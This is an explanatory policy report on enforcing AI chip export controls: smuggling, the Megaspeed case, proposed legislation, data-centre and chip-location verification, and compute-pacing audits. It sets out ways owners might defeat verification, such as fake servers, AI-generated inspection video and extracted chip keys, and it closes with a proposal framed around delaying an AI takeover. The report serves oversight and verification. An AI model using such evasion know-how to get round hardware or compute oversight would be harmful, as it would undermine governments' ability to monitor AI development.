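Nobody knows how many restricted chips have reached China. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024 alone, with a median estimate of 140,000. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) cites data from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, which is more power than Colossus 2 has for its computing equipment. At 1.4 kilowatts each, that would be about 1.1 million H100s, a much larger figure than the think tank's.

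The two figures are hard to compare because one covers a single year and the other is a total in units of electricity. Even the low end of the first estimate matters, because a developer with 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under a year. The median estimate is that smugglers moved almost five times as many chips in a year as the 100-day run requires. But the smuggled chips are presumably spread among many buyers, which makes them less useful for a single large run.

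The government has brought more cases recently. In a joint statement of 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said prosecutors under Trump had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. In one earlier case, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. The departments also reported an eighteen-fold increase in fines since the Biden administration, but that figure covers every kind of export-control case.

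Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company, is the most important investigation. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between it and Nvidia, and investigators suspect that some of the chips went to China. According to the joint statement:

- Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed.
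- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company alongside Singaporean officials.
- The Department of Justice then took over as a criminal investigation.

The New York Times reported that Commerce Department investigators suddenly stopped work after Nvidia intervened, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) gives the official reason for the pause, a request from the Justice Department, and adds that no charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed had been reported by 11 November. Both accounts could be true, because a company can lobby against an inquiry that prosecutors also want to take over. Democrats in Congress are now examining whether Nvidia's contacts with officials affected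 the case, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head (Tang, 2026, *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*), but soon returned to the job. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee questioned him about the smuggling, the sales to Megaspeed and his undisclosed relationship with its former head (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He conceded that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that his company had complied with the law (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear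 on 17 December.

The case complicates one argument for regulating chips, which is that only a few suppliers matter. The Commerce Department could get most of the sales records by asking one company. But that company is among the most valuable in the world, sells to the suspect and has direct access to the president. A regulator that relies on a single supplier for evidence is in a weak position if the supplier's conduct comes into question.

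BIS is also small for the job. It has fewer than 600 staff to handle every controlled product, from chips to aircraft parts. Its budget rose from about $191 million in the 2025 fiscal year to about $235 million in 2026, while the reported Megaspeed deals were worth about fifty times the 2026 budget. The Center for a New American Security noted that in 2025 the bureau had a single export control officer to cover Southeast Asia and Australia. The November rule adds licence applications from five more countries and the harder task of identifying a data centre's customers. Congress may add a duty to track chips after sale, and cloud companies will have to check their customers more closely.

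### The effect on Chinese developers

Chinese developers themselves describe a shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies a 20 percent chance or less of producing one that overtakes the leading American companies within three to five years. He said American companies could devote enormous compute to research on their next models, while Alibaba used most of its compute to serve existing customers.

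Lin's complaint fits the finding that experiments use much more compute than final training runs. A developer short of chips can still carry out one large run, but it can test fewer ideas before choosing what to train. Chip controls may therefore slow research more than Barnett's study of published methods suggested.

Chinese developers have reasons to blame a chip shortage, since doing so can excuse a disappointing model and encourage Beijing to support the industry. But they have also rented chips abroad and bought smuggled or weakened ones, which they would have little reason to do if they had enough chips at home.

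Chinese models have trailed the best American ones, but only by a short time. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the gap had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. It is impossible to say how much of the gap is due to the controls. Chinese companies also started later and had less money, while smuggling, remote access and distillation of American models all helped them catch up.

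November's rule should give better evidence, because it removes a large legal supply on a known date. According to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas data centres. SemiAnalysis instead expects Chinese companies to train at home and use overseas data centres for inference. It has also counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, so a large part of the cost falls on data-centre owners in countries the controls don't target.

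### Whether Chinese chips can fill the gap

Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative, the Ascend 910C. Its rated top speed is roughly four-fifths of an H100's, but Huawei has struggled to produce enough chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. That many would equal about 480,000 H100s, or a third of the computing power in Colossus 2 alone.

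The quality of Huawei's chips is a further limit. As the figures for Horinger showed, they need much more electricity than Nvidia's for the same computing capacity, but China has plenty of electricity, so this makes them more expensive to run without preventing their use. Software is a harder problem. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips and had returned to Nvidia's for training, while still using Huawei's for inference.

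Domestic chips can already run finished models for the public, which matters most to anyone worried about how people use AI. They are a poorer substitute for American chips in training frontier models, where thousands of chips have to work together for months without failing.

Huang argues that controls speed up the substitution. He told the senators that China should have access to earlier generations of technology so that it stays dependent on American infrastructure, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, and its payments fund Huawei's next chip. The buyer's engineers also fix the software problems that would otherwise have kept them with Nvidia. If the result is a complete Chinese supply chain, the United States will have given up its influence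 over Chinese AI in exchange for a few years' delay. Nvidia's financial interest in the policy Huang recommends does not make his argument wrong.

Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing was trying to replace foreign chips well before 2022. Its Made in China 2025 plan, which set targets for domestic chip production, dates from 2015. They also argue that Washington can't keep China dependent on American chips by offering to sell them if Beijing tells companies not to buy. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025 and that Nvidia has now stopped selling licensed H200s, though it still made $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips.

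The reply is most convincing while Chinese factories are the bottleneck. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an imported Nvidia chip adds to China's total instead of displacing a Chinese one. Blocking the import then reduces China's available compute without reducing Huawei's sales. Once China can make as many chips as it wants, this no longer holds and Huang's argument becomes much stronger. How soon that happens depends largely on whether China can get chipmaking machines, so controls on chips and controls on factory equipment depend on each other.

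Countries outside China can also substitute Chinese chips for American ones. The five countries added in November can buy from Huawei if American licences take too long. Techkoll reported that Malaysia is already building two separate national AI systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese. So far Huawei has had few chips to spare for export, but the new rule gives it more potential customers.

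### The AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts

Congress is trying to put parts of the policy into law, where a president could not easily reverse them. It is using the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), whose negotiated text came out on 8 December. Techkoll reported the next day that the bill contains the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which concerns tracking chips after export. None of these was law on 9 December, when the bill was due before the House Rules Committee and then needed a final vote in both chambers. Bloomberg expected Congress to adopt the new controls within days.

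Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Faisal, writing four days before the final text appeared, said the act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Faisal also said it would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips and that it includes language on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres.

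The ban would change little at first, because January's policy does not cover Blackwell. It would mainly stop the administration from raising the limit again, as it did for the H200. The 30-day window could matter more, since it would make each large licence a public political decision. That would check an agency that has reversed itself several times, but it would also make it harder to loosen a control that had stopped working.

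The MATCH Act would apply further up the supply chain. It would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making equipment from ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line. These machines need regular maintenance and parts, so restricting servicing can reduce what China gets from equipment it already owns. An earlier version would have banned servicing of restricted machines in China, but after negotiations, companies would instead need American permission.

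ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year, so the Dutch government has reason to resist. If the allies do not follow within 150 days, Washington will have to choose between enforcing its own law against their companies and accepting a gap in the control that most limits how many chips China can make.

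## Finding data centres, tracking chips and identifying customers

An export licence limits where a chip may go and who may use it. To check whether the owner complies, a regulator needs to know where the large data centres are, which chips are in them and who is renting those chips.

### Finding the facilities

Epoch AI, a research group with no legal powers, keeps one of the most detailed public records of AI data centres. Its *Methodology* explains that staff start with news reports, company announcements and older databases, then look for each building in satellite images. Cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. When staff knew only that Amazon had sites in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, then recognised the buildings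 because they looked like an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

Satellite images also help analysts estimate roughly how much power a site's computers can draw. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so analysts can look at a building's cooling equipment. Free images are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs, but counting fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit listed the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

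Permits can reveal a site's planned power before there is anything to photograph. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so an American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number and power of its generators. Companies often buy enough backup for the whole site, though this is becoming less common at the largest sites. Plans also change, and many local governments do not publish permits online. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone heat images to tell whether a finished site is running. A government could instead ask the electricity company how much power the site draws.

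Epoch AI calculates that its estimate of the power available for computing is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80 percent of the time, so if it estimates 100 megawatts, the true figure is usually between about 70 and 140. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause much bigger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI applied its formula for cooling towers to units that were air-cooled condensers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Estimating the number of chips adds further error, since Epoch AI usually has to guess the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time.

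On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's records covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's working AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The estimate had been 15 percent in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Much of the rest may be in sites below 100 megawatts. Some larger buildings are also hard to assess from above. For example, Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

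Governments could fill many of these gaps by requiring owners to declare their sites, and could then use satellites to look for undeclared ones. Nuclear inspectors learned the value of such searches in Iraq, where they failed to detect a secret weapons programme. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, attribute that failure partly to the inspectors' heavy reliance on visits to facilities.

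### Keeping a record of chips

Epoch AI calculated the 46 percent figure by comparing the compute it had located with the total that manufacturers had sold. A regulator with a chip registry could make the same comparison chip by chip. The registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would update it after every sale or move.

BIS already has some of this information from licence applications and export filings, but these record past shipments, not what a data centre holds today. Only foreign data centres in a pre-approval programme have to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year.

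A chip's chain of custody, from factory to final owner, is difficult to trace because the chip may pass through many sellers. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers such as Dell and Super Micro. A few large distributors also supply a worldwide network of small resellers. Nvidia is not responsible for a reseller's actions unless it knows the reseller plans to divert the chips. American law still binds foreign resellers, but BIS may need help from their governments to see their records.

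Checking samples is more practical than tracking every chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors check the locations and owners of randomly chosen chips, from manufacture to destruction. If a fraction p of the chips is missing, the probability that a random sample of n chips includes none of the missing ones is (1 − p)ⁿ.

- If 1 percent are missing, 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, so checking 300 chips gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.
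- If 10 percent are missing, 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05, so 29 chips are enough.

These numbers are almost the same for a country with 100,000 chips as for one with a million. However, the calculation assumes that the registry is complete and that nobody can pass off another chip as a missing one.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could check chips without sending inspectors to them, by picking serial numbers at random and giving the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or similar office. A smuggler would struggle to get a chip out of China that quickly. Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would be little trouble for owners, because data centres already replace broken chips. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips, about 0.45 percent a year needed replacing.

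At that rate, a country with a million chips replaces 4,500 a year, so returning another 300 would make little difference. A company with 10,000 chips replaces only about 45, so sending 300 to an embassy would be disruptive. Return requests therefore work better for checking a whole country than for checking one suspect, where an inspection may be easier.

Inspectors who visit in person can also be deceived. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The prosecutors allege that the men filled a facility with fake, non-working servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment runs and examine the labels for tampering.

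| Method | Avellar and Grunewald's rating | How an owner might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Checking shipping and sales documents | Low | Forge documents or hide behind shell companies |
| Inspecting in person | High | Install fake servers with copied serial numbers |
| Inspecting by live video | Medium | Replace the video with an AI-generated one |
| Requesting the return of random chips | High | Put a missing chip's serial number on another chip |
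| Timing replies from the chip | High | Interfere with the network or the servers that do the timing |

### Locating a chip by its reply time

The last method in the table does not require a site visit. Advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key, which they can use to sign messages in a way that other devices cannot copy. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes.

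No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

- 10 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 5 milliseconds each way
- 5 milliseconds × 200 kilometres = 1,000 kilometres at most

The time a chip takes to reply to a server limits how far away it can be. The chip is probably much closer than that limit, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to reply. If the server is in Singapore, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away, so it cannot be in China, since even Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A server in Hanoi would need a reply in less than about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, because the border is only about 140 kilometres away.

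A slow reply can't show whether a chip was smuggled, because a legal chip on a congested network could also reply slowly. Using several landmarks narrows down the location, since the chip must be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a statistical approach that uses past delays for each landmark to estimate the most likely location. This is more precise but easier to fool, because a smuggler with a private high-speed cable could send replies faster than past delays would suggest, making the chip appear closer than it is.

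A smuggler could defeat the stricter speed-of-light test only by taking over a landmark server or extracting the secret key from the chip. With the key, an ordinary computer in Singapore could respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) examines one possible defence, which is to recognise the individual chip as well as its key.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this kind of tracking as relatively imprecise, but enforcing export controls mostly requires knowing which country a chip is in. The paper estimates that setting up a system would take two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald think it could take about one year. They put the cost at less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The highest annual figure is only about 5 percent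 of BIS's 2026 budget, and they expect manufacturers to run the servers.

Researchers have already built a basic version of chip tracking for the H100. Alphabet reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, which cites Reuters. In December 2025 Nvidia announced an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in. A year later the company decided to make tracking compulsory for certain foreign customers, according to Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026).

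Reply times only help when a chip is running and connected to a network, not while it is in a box or a warehouse. They are also mostly no help with chips that have already been smuggled, since whoever has them is unlikely to install the tracking software. For newly exported chips, though, failure to connect is useful evidence. If 5,000 chips that should be in Malaysia never connect, BIS knows to send an inspector there.

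### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require such a check on every advanced data-centre chip that leaves the United States. Eight House members from both parties introduced it in May 2025, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Shortly before Huang's Senate hearing, the chair of the Banking Committee agreed to let it into the pending 2027 defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

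Representative Bill Huizenga offered a detailed version in June. Negotiators may have changed parts of it since. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would let the secretary of commerce choose among several ways of checking chips:

- regular inspections or inventories where the chips are supposed to be
- regular statements from an American company, or its subsidiary, that it still controls all of its chips
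- location checks using landmark servers
- any other method that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies. Amazon might therefore only have to certify the chips in its Malaysian data centres, while a local company would have to accept location checks.

| Time after the bill becomes law | What has to happen | Date if that is late December 2026 |
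|---|---|---|
| 210 days | The secretary recommends methods to Congress | July 2027 |
| 270 days | The secretary publishes draft rules | September 2027 |
| One year | Final rules require a security method for exported chips | December 2027 |
| Two years | The secretary completes a first review of stronger methods | December 2028 |
| Up to two years after that review | The secretary may require stronger methods | December 2030 |

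The original bill gave the secretary 180 days to impose the main requirement. A July 2025 redraft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended this to a year. Other parts have become weaker too. The version the committee passed in March 2026 required companies to tell BIS when they could not confirm that a chip was still in an allowed place, but the June version let the secretary decide whether to require this. It also let the secretary waive any rule that put an undue burden on American competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and meeting other conditions.

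In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Laiba Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, points out two other weaknesses. She notes that the inspections only have to be "periodic", so owners might know when to expect them and have time to hide that chips are missing. She also objects that the bill allows the Department of Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user but does not require it to. This objection is probably the more important one, because without that record the government would have no list from which to choose chips at random.

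The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's own staff told him in technical discussions "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

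The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says that Nvidia has described software-based location checks as "technically feasible to develop". It also accuses trade associations of setting an impossible condition, because they want proof that the system works worldwide before the government requires anyone to use it.

Nvidia can probably build the system, given the H100 prototype and its own tracking tool. It is less certain how well the system would work against smugglers who control their own networks, as the industry fairly points out. The government could find out how often the system is wrong by starting in a few high-risk countries and inspecting some of the chips that pass.

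Another objection is that tracking could make the chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit the new software to compromise the systems that rely on the chips. Huizenga's version partly addresses this by stating that it does not direct the secretary to require a remote off switch, physical changes to chips or anything that would seriously weaken their security. Foster wants to go further and plans to introduce a bill next year requiring advanced chips to have a valid licence before they could connect.

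### Identifying the customer

A company in Shenzhen can remotely use a chip that never leaves Malaysia. Since November 2026, American chip export rules have depended partly on whom a data centre serves, so enforcing them requires finding out who its customers really are.

Banks have long had to run know-your-customer checks, which are meant to establish who controls an account. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) similarly advises chip exporters to look for warning signs, such as an order that does not fit the buyer's business. Avellar and Grunewald would add software that searches company records for hidden links to restricted firms. These checks can stop a sale to a front company, but an honest buyer can still rent its chips to someone else once they arrive.

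In January 2024, the United States proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and of the people who ultimately owned the accounts, and to make sure that foreign resellers did the same. The rule grew out of an order Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers under false names. Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who were training large models that could help with cyberattacks.

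The Department of Commerce had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the reporting duty, but the 2021 order on identity checks remained in place. According to Chris McGuire, a former official on Biden's National Security Council, the defence bill now before Congress would instead make the department require licences for remote access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

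A rule limited to foreign customers still requires a provider to check Americans, because it cannot know who is foreign without checking. A usage threshold can spare most Americans a full investigation. The 10^26 FLOP training run described earlier takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s, and DeepSeek's much smaller V3 took millions. A provider could ask for only an email address and a payment card from someone renting eight chips for a weekend, and fully investigate only customers who use hundreds of thousands of chip-hours.

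A large customer might try to stay below the threshold by using several providers or opening accounts under different names. If each provider reported its biggest customers and their owners to the government, officials could add up the totals. Splitting one training run between providers is also harder than buying computing from several of them, because the chips have to keep exchanging data.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) propose giving cloud companies a wider role as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. The companies would protect models and data centres from attack, keep records of large customers, check what those customers report and act against any that break the rules. For example, a law might require developers to notify the government of very large training runs. A cloud provider that saw a customer approach 70 million chip-hours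 could then ask for proof of notification and suspend the account if there was none. The provider would mostly need information it already collects for billing and maintenance.

This arrangement would save governments a lot of work, since a few companies own most of the world's AI compute. But it gives those companies power over their competitors. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic while developing rival models, so it would decide whether one of its main competitors had broken the rules. Cloud companies would also lose revenue whenever they suspended a large customer, which gives them a reason to overlook violations. And the arrangement does not cover a developer that trains on its own chips, as Google does.

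## Checking what a data centre is computing

Identity checks can show who is renting a cluster, but not what the cluster is doing. The 29,000 H100 chips in the earlier example could spend 100 days training a frontier model or answering about a trillion chatbot messages, with the same owner, the same customer and roughly the same electricity use. The difference often doesn't matter for export controls, because they limit who gets the chips at all. But to enforce a law or treaty that limits training, someone has to check the *workload*, meaning the jobs the chips run.

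Regulators rely on developers to report their own training compute. Samar Ansari of the University of Chester notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that none of the EU, the United States and Britain has an independent technical way to check those reports. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling AI hardware, from usable today to speculative.

### What operators and inspectors can see

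The easiest evidence to get is the usage data that cloud companies already hold for billing. Software can also guess what kind of job is running. Researchers trained classifiers on records of power draw, network traffic and how busy each chip was in an MIT computing cluster, and these recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs.

Even a classifier that correctly identifies 95 percent of both AI training jobs and other jobs would produce many false alarms. If a provider ran 10,000 jobs, of which 100 were AI training, the classifier would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others. A regulator interested only in the largest runs could discard most of the false alarms by ignoring smaller jobs. Deception is a harder problem, because nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against a customer who disguises a training run. They also do worse when a developer spreads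 a run over several providers.

Electricity meters give less precise evidence. Training a large model draws a high, steady load for days or weeks. BLOOM, an open-weight model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. The 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example would average about 40 megawatts. A meter can show that a large cluster is busy, but it cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. No published study gives the rate of false alarms.

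Inspectors can read job logs and code, question staff and compare what they find with meter readings. Ansari rates inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. The most demanding audits that researchers have proposed would add short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, but the researchers do not think such audits are feasible yet.

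### What the chips themselves could prove

Manufacturers could make large training runs physically difficult by building chips that communicate quickly only within a small approved group, since chips that share a training run have to exchange data constantly. The Bureau of Industry and Security once asked for comments on a limit of 1 gigabyte a second on communication with chips outside the group. However, developers are learning to train with much less communication. Start-ups have pretrained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, linked at ordinary internet speeds.

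Other mechanisms would let a developer prove what it had run. The H100 contains a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area that can sign a statement about the program running inside it. A developer could use this to show a regulator that it had run a particular safety test, without revealing the model. In April 2026 Ansari reported that these environments did not yet work across several chips, which ruled them out for a frontier training run.

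A developer could also keep a transcript of its training for an inspector to replay:

1. During the run, the chips regularly save a snapshot of the model's weights and record which data they used in between.
2. The developer gives the inspector a *hash* of each snapshot, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.
3. The inspector picks a stretch of the run, starts from the earlier snapshot and repeats the training on the recorded data.
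4. If the result matches the next snapshot, the record of that stretch is probably genuine.

Repeating 1 percent of a 10^26 FLOP run would take 10^24 FLOP, which 290 H100s could do in 100 days. The inspector would also need the weights and the data, so the proposal's designer suggests doing the work on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. A genuine transcript does not show that the developer's other chips were idle, so an inspector also has to account for all the chip-hours.

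Meters inside the chips could help show what a data centre is computing. The H100 already has counters for operations and data traffic, but its owner can access them through ordinary firmware, so they are useful mainly when the owner cooperates. A more ambitious design would put 10,000 small security blocks across each chip. Each block has an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, and it disables part of the chip when the allowance runs out. Each block would need up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million, or half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case to check everything that enters or leaves the AI chip, which might slow the chip down.

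| Mechanism | What it offers a checker | Main weakness | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud usage records | Chip types, hours, power and network traffic | Miss chips that a developer owns | Usable now |
| Workload classifiers | A guess at whether a job is AI training | Untested against disguise | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
| Power monitoring | The rough scale of activity | Cannot identify the type of computation | Usable now for rough detection |
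| Inspection | Logs, code, hardware and staff | Labour-intensive and not continuous | Usable now |
| Trusted execution environments | Proof of which program ran | Did not yet cover many chips at once | Needs research |
| Training transcripts | Proof of how a developer made a model | Methods are immature | Needs research |
| Meters in chips | A count of operations | No working prototype | Needs research |
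| Slow links built into chips | A limit on the size of clusters | New training methods need less communication | Speculative |

Most of the mechanisms that work now need the operator's cooperation, while those a treaty between rivals would most need still require research. Ansari cites an estimate that meters and similar features would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, then another 4 years to spread widely enough. If chip companies started now, they would be in general use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari argues that the chips would not have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering left traces, which is similar to the standard nuclear inspectors use.

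### Limiting the share of compute that improves models

A government that wants to slow AI development does not have to wait for new chips if it can send auditors into AI companies. In 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support work on tools for controlling the speed of development. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what "pacing" means in practice and that many of the available mechanisms are flawed. He still expects governments to try pacing, and wants better methods ready before they do.

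*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) contains one of the most detailed plans. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, through a four-step process, and then move some of it away from *capabilities research*, the work of making models more capable.

The company keeps a log of every chip-hour it uses. Each entry records the type of chip, the time and who started the job. Entries for research also include the code, the datasets and links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. Entries for inference also include the model, the amount of text processed and whether the output is later used in training. They include transcripts unless the company has promised the customer not to keep them.

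The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. AI classifiers and human reviewers then identify which jobs count as capabilities research. Capabilities research covers training runs, experiments with algorithms, producing training data, and any inference that supports this work. The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle, including spare chips and new racks not yet in use.

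**Disclosure.** The company publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it did not classify as capabilities research. Larger projects are more likely to appear in the sample. A project that used 10 percent of the compute classified this way would have about a 96 percent chance of appearing at least once in 30 draws, and one that used 1 percent would have about a 26 percent chance.

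**Audit.** An independent auditor checks the disclosure. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides this into two tasks. The auditor has to confirm that the compute it can see is doing what the company claims, and that the company uses no other compute. The second task requires records from outside the company, because developers rent many of their chips. An auditor could compare the company's logs with cloud providers' bills and, if one existed, a chip registry.

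Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version of this audit could withstand companies that try to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent with additional measures. If that means 6 percent of total compute, a company that reported using 20 percent for capabilities research might be using 26 percent.

### From two thirds to 20 percent

In a blog version published the next day, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an example of a company's compute before and after the change. Some customer conversations count towards the capabilities total because the company trains on them.

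| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer conversations used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Capabilities total** | **66%** | **20%** |

The company frees 46 percent of its compute and gives 32 percentage points to customers, 7 to misuse classifiers and 7 to other research. Every active use outside capabilities research therefore grows by a factor of about 2.7.

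Progress would slow by less than the cut in compute, because research also needs people, or AI agents, to think of ideas and write code. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour stays the same:

- 20 ÷ 66 = 0.30, so research compute falls to 30 percent of its previous level
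- 0.30^0.45 ≈ 0.58, so software progress continues at about 58 percent of its previous speed

If AI agents did all the research and ran on the same restricted chips, labour would shrink too, and progress would fall to about 30 percent. A cap might therefore slow progress more as companies automate their research. Tadepalli supports restricting research compute because he thinks growth in that compute explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after accounting for the extra compute Anthropic would have wanted for its more productive researchers.

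The cap would not prevent large training runs. A company with a million H100-equivalents could still use 200,000 of them for capabilities research, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about two weeks at the speed assumed earlier. Because the cap limits a share of compute, the amount allowed would also grow with the company's total. If that total doubled every year, 20 percent of it would exceed 66 percent of the original total in less than two years.

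Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, by a year. They expect one year to be too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to arrange something more durable. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

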